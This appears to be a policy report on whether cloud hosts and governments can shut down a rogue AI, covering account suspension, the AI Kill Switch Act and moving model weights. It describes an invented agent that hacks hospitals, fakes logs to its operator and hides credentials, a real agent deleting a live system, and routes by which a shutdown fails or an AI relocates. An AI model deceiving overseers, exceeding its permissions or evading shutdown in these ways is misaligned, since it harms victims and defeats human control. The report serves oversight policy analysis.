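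Some developers host their own AI models. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company could notice a problem and withdraw service. Heim and colleagues want oversight rules to cover such companies too, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by treating its computing as internal. Anthropic is also moving towards hosting its own models. The prospectus describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which the company will lease computing in data centres that partners run for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

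Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because it was about to sell shares to the public, but they are not typical of AI companies. A start-up that rents a few hundred accelerators has no $110 billion contract, and its host probably owns no shares in it. The host could drop it about as easily as AWS dropped Parler.

### An AI that nobody answers for

An AI program with no accountable operator would have none of this protection. It would have no lawyers to ask for an emergency order, as Parler's did, no large contract, and no paying customers to complain if it went offline. Cloudflare worried for years about the precedent it would set by judging its customers' speech, but a host that removed an unclaimed program would not be restricting anyone's speech.

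The host might not need to know that the program was an AI to drop it. Cloud companies already use software to find stolen accounts and customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. A program that took over an account and ran its accelerators at full power could look similar to these. Automated systems can suspend an account without a person deciding to, as Google's apparently did with Railway. Unlike Railway, an unclaimed program would have no account manager to call.

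Unpaid bills could have the same effect with even less attention from the host. If someone abandoned a server and the payment card expired, the host would eventually switch the machine off, as it would for any other customer. This kind of AI would therefore probably be cut off sooner than the websites, which AWS and Cloudflare tolerated for weeks and months, provided that something triggers the software.

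The danger is that nothing would alert the host to an AI. If the program paid on time, used modest amounts of computing and made no attacks that its victims noticed, the host would have little to find. Parler, 8chan and Kiwi Farms each eventually did something that reporters and campaigners could point to, but this program could stay on its server for as long as the bills were paid.

A program on a legitimate customer's account is harder to remove, even after somebody notices it. Bollinger and colleagues think the more immediate risk is an AI that an organisation deploys itself and that then goes beyond what its operators intended. They cite an AWS coding agent that was given a routine repair job in December 2025. By their account, it decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An outside host would have seen an authorised program using valid permissions. Suspending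 the account would have stopped the agent, but also everything else the customer was running.

A host in that position would normally contact the customer first, and the customer could shut off only the agent. But if the agent controlled the account, it might answer the host itself. A capable language model can write a convincing appeal and file a support ticket, so the host could no longer tell from emails alone whether a person was there. Identity checks could be more useful then than when the account was opened, because the host could refuse to restore service until it had spoken to the person whose documents it held.

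## Can a government make a host cut off an AI?

Executives at AWS and Cloudflare chose to cut off Parler, 8chan and Kiwi Farms without an order from any court or agency. A US government order to drop Parler over its users' posts would probably have violated the First Amendment. An order to stop an AI from breaking into computers would raise much less of a First Amendment problem, because hacking isn't protected speech. Officials might need such an order if a host refused to act or took too long.

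### The last of six steps

The bluntest way to stop a program is to cut the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, asked whether US authorities could do this to an AI that had escaped its operators' control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. They treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise:

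| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the AI voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
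| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force networks to disconnect it | Transit providers and other network companies | One overlooked connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

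A host that closes a customer's account acts at the second step. The networks that blocked Kiwi Farms voluntarily did what they would be forced to do at the fifth step, and the forum found routes around them.

Colgan and colleagues concentrate on a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that somebody can identify. They set aside threats to civilisation because officials facing one might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it on capacity leased in a colocation data centre, whose operator rents space, power and network connections to many customers. The developer's licence limits what the firm may build, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

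Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. This example is invented, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also used stolen credentials and another company's servers without their developer noticing.

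Colgan and colleagues argue that every earlier step could fail at once because a capable AI would try to make that happen, by deceiving or threatening the people who could stop it or by taking over the systems that would carry out a shutdown.

### Data centres that kept running without the grid

Even if officials agreed to cut the power, they might not be able to. The paper describes five ways an order could fail. For example, officials might not be able to find the building where the AI is running, the site might have backup power, or it might be unclear who has the legal authority. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in this kind of emergency.

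Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. These are probably two of the three such events that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has recorded since 2024. The largest began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line in northern Virginia out of service and data centres in the area switched to their own power supplies. Wharton (2026) reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid, roughly the output of four nuclear reactors. Backup power kept the data centres computing without interruption, as Savalia (2026) explains in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*.

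The US government has relied on this ability. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the Energy Department repeatedly issued emergency orders letting grid operators push data centres onto their own generators during heat waves, including six orders for PJM between May and July. Officials can therefore take a data centre off the grid quickly when electricity is short, but they expect its generators to keep it running.

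Cutting off many data centres at once could also harm everyone else on the grid. PJM reported that the sudden loss of demand in July made voltage and frequency spike. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, wrote its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* after the first of the three events. The review warns operators to expect more such losses as data centres multiply.

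### Closing the account instead

A host can stop running a customer's programs on its own machines without cutting the electricity, as Google did when it suspended Railway's account. The operator of a colocation data centre may have no way to log in to a customer's machines, but it can unplug their network cables or switch off the power to their racks. Backup power doesn't prevent this, because the switch is between the generators and the machines.

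| Obstacle | Cutting grid power | Closing an account |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Keeps the machines running | Irrelevant |
| Finding the AI | Officials must identify the building | The host must identify the account, which may belong to someone else |
| Harm to others | Can affect everyone in the building, and the grid | Affects that account's owner and users |
| An unwilling company | Officials need a legal power over the utility or grid operator | Officials need a legal power over the host |
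| Copies elsewhere | Keep running | Keep running |

The host in the Brown example would have to weigh hospitals' complaints about attacks from its building against the denials and clean logs of a verified customer that paid its bills. Hosting contracts are written for such situations. AWS's agreement, for instance, lets it suspend a customer immediately over a security risk, without proving who is at fault. A host with similar terms could stop the agent within hours if it wanted to.

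A host might still refuse because it fears that a large customer such as Anthropic would treat the suspension as a breach and stop its minimum payments. A government order would probably reduce that risk, since a supplier that stops service because the law requires it has a much better defence than one that acted on suspicion. So the power to compel a host could matter even if the host already wanted to cut off the AI.

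### How fast is a court?

If companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to shut down an AI, and that cutting off its electricity is a weak backstop at best. US judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, and in urgent cases they can do so without hearing the other side. But officials would need to know which company to name, have evidence linking its machines to the harm, and find a law that entitled them to an order. An ordinary dispute can take longer, as it did when a judge took ten days to rule on Parler's emergency request.

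A few days could be too long. Heatmap reports that the paper warns an agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court order took effect. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an AI that can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their argument for a power cut applies only to slower agents, and an order against a host has the same limit.

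The paper also covers only US authority. Authorities elsewhere can seize a host's machines, but in the Stark Industries case, Dutch authorities did so a year after the EU imposed sanctions.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would let officials act without going to court first. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Work on the bill had probably begun for other reasons, since a draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) nonetheless describes the attack as the breach that prompted the bill.

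The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates' income. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

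Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

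The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines this as any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
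- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have to obey as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and records, and notify users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The request to the Secretary would not pause the order, so the company, like Parler, would be offline while it argued.

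A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so each day of violating the emergency provisions could cost it about 15 days of that revenue. The largest AI companies could bear the fine much more easily. DHS could impose fines only after notice and a hearing, which would take time. If a company refused to switch off its model, DHS's other option would be to ask the Attorney General to sue, so the bill would avoid the courts only if the company obeyed.

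It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and concerns systems offered to third parties. The attack began inside a test of hacking ability, and one of the models was unreleased. But the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of the environment by the time its agents reached Hugging Face.

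In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress met in January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Would the bill bind a host?

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the kill-switch requirement as applying to developers of the most powerful AI systems, and the bill's definitions mostly fit that description. A company that only rents out servers would not be covered, because it isn't offering anyone the model that a customer runs on them.

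The bill might cover Amazon and Google because they sell Anthropic's models. If DHS decided that it did, it could order them to stop offering a model, but the bill would still not clearly let it order them to close the account of a customer running its own model. Even the largest fine might not deter such a host much. Amazon would risk $20 million a day by disobeying, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $30 million a day.

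The bill would do little about the agent in the Brown example. The model's developer would probably be covered but has no control over the adapted agent. The mid-sized firm that runs it probably earns too little to be covered, and the data centre operator only rents out capacity. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI without working out how to carry out the decision. Lieu's bill does require developers to build the controls, but those controls don't work on a copy running on somebody else's machines. DHS could revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and might try to add hosts, but a host would probably challenge that in court.

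An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on hosts that operate large computing clusters as well as on AI developers. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. If a customer used enough computing to train one of the most expensive models, the host would have had to verify the customer's identity and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

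SB 1047 would probably have missed the Brown agent too, because its duty on hosts depended on how much computing a customer used. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so an AI can run in many more places than it could have been trained in, most of them smaller and harder to notice. To reach such an agent, a law would have to cover ordinary hosts, including those whose customers rent only a few accelerators.

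Another state could try to require hosts to be able to shut down a customer. The FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in Congress, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shutdown requirement for hosts does not obviously fall into any of those categories.

### Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government has already used existing powers to make an AI company withdraw its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model could then find weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them.

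The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

Since all of this happened in June, the models were unavailable for less than 30 days. Parler was offline longer, for 35 days, but the two interruptions are hard to compare because Anthropic still had its weights, servers and suppliers, and could restore the service once the government allowed it. Roll Call does not report how many hours Anthropic took to comply.

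The case suggests that a government can act quickly against a company that cooperates. The Commerce Department used a power it already had and gave the order to the developer, Anthropic, which could withdraw the models everywhere at once. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's hosts, had found the problem, but the government did not need Amazon to close an account. It would have needed a host's help if Anthropic had refused.

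The order also affected far more people than it had to, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. If it had been able to, most American customers could have kept their access. This supports the part of Lieu's bill that would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts.

Export controls restrict whom a company may serve. They would have no effect on an AI program that no company controlled unless officials could find its host.

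### Who decides that it is an emergency?

In the website cases, operators took weeks or months to decide to act, then carried out the decision quickly. A government might be just as slow to decide. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that governments and companies lacked a common way to analyse the risk and did not agree on which warning signs mattered most.

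Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on a definition with developers, track computing resources and consider requiring incident reports. They also recommended that developers write down who to alert and when, and rehearse the procedure regularly. They warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anybody noticed.

Lieu's bill, which came a year later, would create a legal definition and require companies to report incidents. But they would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's agents used outside servers for ten days before the alert that led the company to stop them. If OpenAI had then taken the full 15 days to report, DHS might not have heard from it until early August, long after the attack was over.

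People who fear government power have criticized the definition. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), a commentary carried by the Baltimore radio station WCBM, claimed that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". This is exaggerated, because the Secretary would have to find that a covered incident had occurred, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company appealed. But the objection has some basis, because loss of control could include a model disobeying an instruction in any "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define. Models disobey instructions fairly often, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident.

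Others think a shutdown could be more dangerous than the AI. A 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner is titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. Hospitals and utilities that rely on a model would lose it without having done anything wrong, and a control that can stop every copy of a widely used model would attract attackers. The bill partly accounts for the first problem by directing DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. It doesn't specify how companies should protect the controls.

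The bill's supporters answer that companies may not be able to stop their own models when they need to. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees they can. Advanced AI systems are hard to shut down because they run on many machines, with "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

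After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, Axios reports. These could stop an agent long before an official had read the first report about it, but they could also stop the wrong thing, as Google did with Railway.

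## Could an AI move to another host as the websites did?

A host or official who shuts down an AI stops it only on the machines they control. The websites came back once they had their data, working software and a supplier willing to take them. WikiLeaks already had a second host and returned within hours, while Parler spent five weeks finding one that was large enough and willing. An AI has the same needs. Most of what it has to move is a single file, but a large model runs well only on machines that are much scarcer than web servers.

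### A terabyte in 13 minutes

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills a terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, if each parameter takes one byte. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, can copy the model in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, the copy would take about two and a quarter hours. Both times are negligible compared with the 35 days Parler spent offline.

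The new host then has to load the weights into the memory of its accelerators. AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to the price index *Cloud GPU Rental*, so a terabyte of weights needs at least six of them, which would leave about 150 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. In practice a customer would probably rent one machine with eight, because the chips have to exchange data constantly while the model writes an answer, and chips spread across six hosts would be far too slow.

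The lowest price for an MI300X in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* is $1.11 an hour, or about $6,400 a month for eight. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists Nvidia's newer B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026, or about $62,500 a month for eight. Running a single copy of a very large model on eight chips would therefore cost more than the $1,175 a month Gab paid its host in 2019, but less than Parler's AWS bill of more than $300,000. The cheapest offers often let the host take the chips back when another customer will pay more.

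One copy of a model is enough to run an agent or answer a modest number of people at once. A service with millions of users needs many copies, along with systems that handle logins and billing and distribute requests among the copies. An AI company that lost its only host could therefore have its model answering questions again the same day but be unable to serve most of its customers for weeks.

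### Are there chips to spare?

AI chips became easier to rent in autumn 2026. SpaceX, which rents accelerators to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for this cut, and adds that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX is offering to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some AI start-ups are renting out leased capacity they turned out not to need.

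The surplus may not be large. Faisal also mentions that some price indexes have stayed fairly steady, although their data come mostly from specialist chip-rental firms and leave out much of what the biggest cloud providers do. In Parekh's figures, the B200, another Blackwell chip, is about 9% cheaper than in early November but still 48% more expensive than in late August.

A customer who needs only eight chips has many hosts to choose from. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) based its advertised price for one type of chip on offers from 34 providers. Replacing a large AI company's main host would be harder. SpaceX's 50,000 H200s would cost about $2.2 billion a year at $5 an hour each, while Anthropic has promised Amazon an average of $11 billion a year. By that measure, Anthropic would need five such clusters to replace Amazon,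 and it made the news when just one became available. The comparison is crude because large customers negotiate their own prices and Amazon's chips are not H200s, but it suggests that the largest AI companies, like Parler, have few suppliers with enough capacity for them.

Even a small customer has to pay for hosting. Parler lost its card processor along with its host, but it was still a company with a wealthy backer. An AI with no accountable operator would have to find money or run on someone else's account, which it would lose when the owner noticed.

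Software can also slow a move. Amazon and Google design their own accelerators, and programs written for Nvidia's chips don't run on them unchanged. Engineers have to adapt the software, then check that the model is still fast and answers as well as before. A developer that has used only one kind of chip could need weeks for this, as Parler's engineers apparently did to adapt their site's software.

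### What one host's refusal would stop

How much a cut-off matters depends heavily on who already has the weights.

| Situation | What one host can take away | What limits the return |
|---|---|---|
| A company already on several clouds | Part of its capacity, and customers who buy through that host | Spare accelerators at its other hosts |
| An openly published model | One customer's copy | Payment, and any records that only the old host had |
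| A closed model on a single host | The whole service | Finding a host with enough room that the developer trusts with the weights |

Anthropic is the best-documented company in the first situation. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, about a third of it to Amazon. If each provider's share of the computing power matches its share of the payments, losing Amazon would leave Anthropic with about two-thirds of what it gets from the three, plus whatever it rents from SpaceX. Its models would stay online, but the company would probably have to ration them, perhaps by slowing down free users first. Businesses that buy the models through Amazon would have to sign up somewhere else.

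This is close to what protected WikiLeaks, and Anthropic has a further advantage because its software already works at each host. But an arrangement that looks spread out may still depend on one provider for something essential, as Railway's did when its routing table expired. An outsider can't tell from a list of contracts where a company keeps its login system.

Several hosts might also act at once, as AWS, Apple and Google did against Parler. If an AI did something terrible enough to make Amazon cut it off, Google and Microsoft would hear about it too and might do the same. Running a service on three clouds protects it well against one host's mistake or commercial grudge, but much less against an event that alarms all three.

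### A model that anyone can download

The Chinese technology company Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 32 gigabytes. It can be copied over the 10-gigabit link in 26 seconds and fits easily on one MI300X chip. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental* listed an MI300X at 50 cents an hour, or $360 a month, less than a third of what Gab paid for its website. The model is far weaker than the best of 2026, but running a larger published model only requires more chips.

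When a host drops a customer running a model with published weights, it removes only that copy. The customer can download the weights again or pay a company that already runs the model for access. The model itself doesn't have to move and has no downtime, because other copies keep running. Even a developer such as Alibaba could not recall a model after publishing its weights, much as Mastodon's developers could not stop Gab from using their software.

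A customer may still lose a good deal. An agent that has worked for months accumulates notes, files and access to other services. If these existed only on the old host, the replacement is the same model without that history. A company that has trained a published model further on its own data may also lose the modified version. An ordinary backup protects against both losses, and it only has to cover what nobody else has a copy of.

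If an AI has no accountable operator, publication of its weights removes one obstacle to its return, because nobody has to hand them over. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper, reports that models completed every step of copying themselves to other machines in a test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review that rated two studies from 2025, calls the evidence conflicting and finds that neither study showed a model continuing to copy itself without human help under realistic conditions.

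### A model that its developer guards

Suppose a start-up has trained a closed model, one whose weights it keeps secret, and runs it at a single host. If the host drops the start-up, the service stops. The start-up can load a backup at another host, and if it needs only a few hundred accelerators, it should be able to find them in late 2026.

But the start-up won't want to use just any host. Whoever controls a machine may be able to copy what is in its memory, including the model's weights, which may be the most valuable thing the start-up owns. A developer that moves to a disreputable host could permanently lose its model to a competitor, while a forum that does so risks unreliable service. Most of the cheap offers in the price tables are therefore no use to the developer. The more a developer has spent on its model, the fewer hosts it can accept, so a closed model is harder to move than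 its size suggests.

Moving the weights abroad is now a little simpler legally. A January 2025 rule would have put certain model weights under US export control, but the government never enforced it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed the category covering those weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules.

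An agent that uses a closed model over the internet can move its own program to another host, but it can't take the model along. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have replaced Modal's servers with another host's, but they could not have replaced OpenAI's. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, changing hosts would not have helped the programs that relied on them.

For a model whose weights are guarded, the developer's decision matters much more than any one host's, unless the developer has only one host. If someone stole the weights, they could run the model wherever there were enough chips, and the developer could only ask each host in turn to drop it, as campaigners did with Kiwi Farms.

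### Who would take an unwanted AI?

8chan and Kiwi Farms survived because a few hosts accepted customers that others refused. Small and little-known companies do offer accelerators. GPUTable covers more than 35 providers, from AWS and Microsoft's Azure to marketplaces where outside owners rent out their machines. Some of those machines have gaming cards that rent for about 4 cents an hour.

Small hosts aren't necessarily permissive. Voxility and CNServers were obscure too, and they dropped their notorious customers within hours or minutes. There seems to be no well-documented bulletproof host for accelerators, and one likely reason is the cost of the hardware. A host can fill a rack with second-hand web servers cheaply, but a cluster of recent accelerators costs many millions, usually borrowed, and lenders prefer hosts with reputable customers. While chips were scarce, hosts could also choose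 whom to serve.

A surplus weakens both reasons, because a host with loan payments due and idle chips has less incentive to turn customers away. Reselling could have a similar effect. When a start-up sublets spare capacity, the host may know only the start-up, much as CNServers did not know about 8kun. Brokers told The Information that they expect more such deals, but neither they nor anyone else has reported one involving a dangerous customer.

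The AI hosts that most resemble the fringe web hosts have so far served ordinary Chinese companies. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, so Chinese companies have rented them abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, a much larger company, signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. These arrangements were legal, and nobody accused the hosts of ignoring abuse. They show that customers who can't buy chips can still rent large numbers of them, provided that the host's own government and suppliers don't object.

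### Nvidia and its customers' customers

Those suppliers have begun to take a financial interest in cloud companies. Nvidia makes most of the accelerators that cloud companies rent out, and in July 2026 it introduced the AI Compute Partnership for smaller cloud firms that had trouble borrowing. Nvidia promised to rent any capacity they could not sell, in return for a share of their revenue.

In August the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported that Nvidia had told some of these cloud firms they could rent out its chips only to customers it approved, and that it preferred several small AI companies to one large one. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) summarises the reports. Some cloud firms objected that choosing customers was their own business, and some Nvidia employees worried about antitrust law. The Journal wrote that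 Nvidia had paused some of the deals. Nvidia disputed this and said the new business model was "still in place", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The statement quoted there did not address whether Nvidia had asked to approve customers.

A second report followed in November. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account, based on five people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had told its partners to sell at least 51% of their services to companies outside China. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly passed on the instruction by word of mouth, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

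These reports describe a supplier trying to influence who may rent from its customers, the kind of pressure that kept 8chan offline. Nvidia also has a lot of financial leverage over these customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for the smaller AI clouds, or "neoclouds". A cloud firm that relies on Nvidia to rent its unused machines would hesitate to accept a tenant Nvidia disliked.

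However, Nvidia's influence works much more slowly than Voxility's did. Voxility supplied a continuous service and could end it in a morning. Nvidia sells chips that keep running after delivery, so its main threat is to withhold the next shipment or guarantee. Doing so could decide over a year or two which companies get space in new data centres, but it would have little effect on an AI already running on delivered chips.

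There is no report that Nvidia has rejected a customer because of how its AI behaved. The August reports are about Nvidia's commercial preferences, and the November report is about China. If Nvidia did arrange for many cloud providers to refuse an AI company, that company might have a better antitrust case than Parler had.

### Renting chips across borders

The US government is restricting the same market through a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. If a data centre starts serving such a company after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a licence too. The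 rule also makes data centres investigate who owns and controls their customers.

Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. In effect, the government has given some large AI customers notice that their hosts may have to drop them, and far more notice than Parler had. How many of these customers find other accelerators by then, and where, will be better evidence of whether an AI company can change hosts than any of the website cases. Parekh reports that SemiAnalysis expects the rule to send more chips to the United States, which would help American developers who need a new host but make hosts scarcer for Chinese developers.

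Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million in total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are far above it, while eight H200s, enough for one copy of the trillion-parameter model, come to about 1% of it. The rule therefore affects companies that train models or serve many people, but hardly affects anyone who wants to keep a single copy running.

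The rule targets data centres abroad. Tan explains that the bureau has little power over a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because no chip leaves the country. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would change this by treating remote access to a chip as an export. The bureau could then require cloud companies to check their buyers and users, and penalise companies that don't. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised one.

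Supporters think it is illogical to forbid selling a chip to a customer who may still rent it. Opponents doubt that hosts could reliably identify who is behind a renter, and Tan adds that the bureau already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware. He also points out that US intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese companies that use American clouds. These arguments are about rivalry with China, and the bill would sort customers by who they are, regardless of what their AI does. But a host that had checked its large customers could more easily trace a harmful AI to somebody, and an AI with no owner could not pose for long as a customer above the limit.

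The Cloud Security Act, a separate proposal, comes closer to addressing the problem of noticing an AI's conduct. Two members of Congress introduced the bill in June 2026, and it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It was written with foreign adversaries in mind, and a host would still have to suspect misuse before reporting it.

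Tan warns that strict rules could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Hosts that bought them would have much less to fear from Nvidia or from American export controls, and some might take customers that others refused. For now, Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export, so these hosts could serve small customers long before they could serve one with millions of users.
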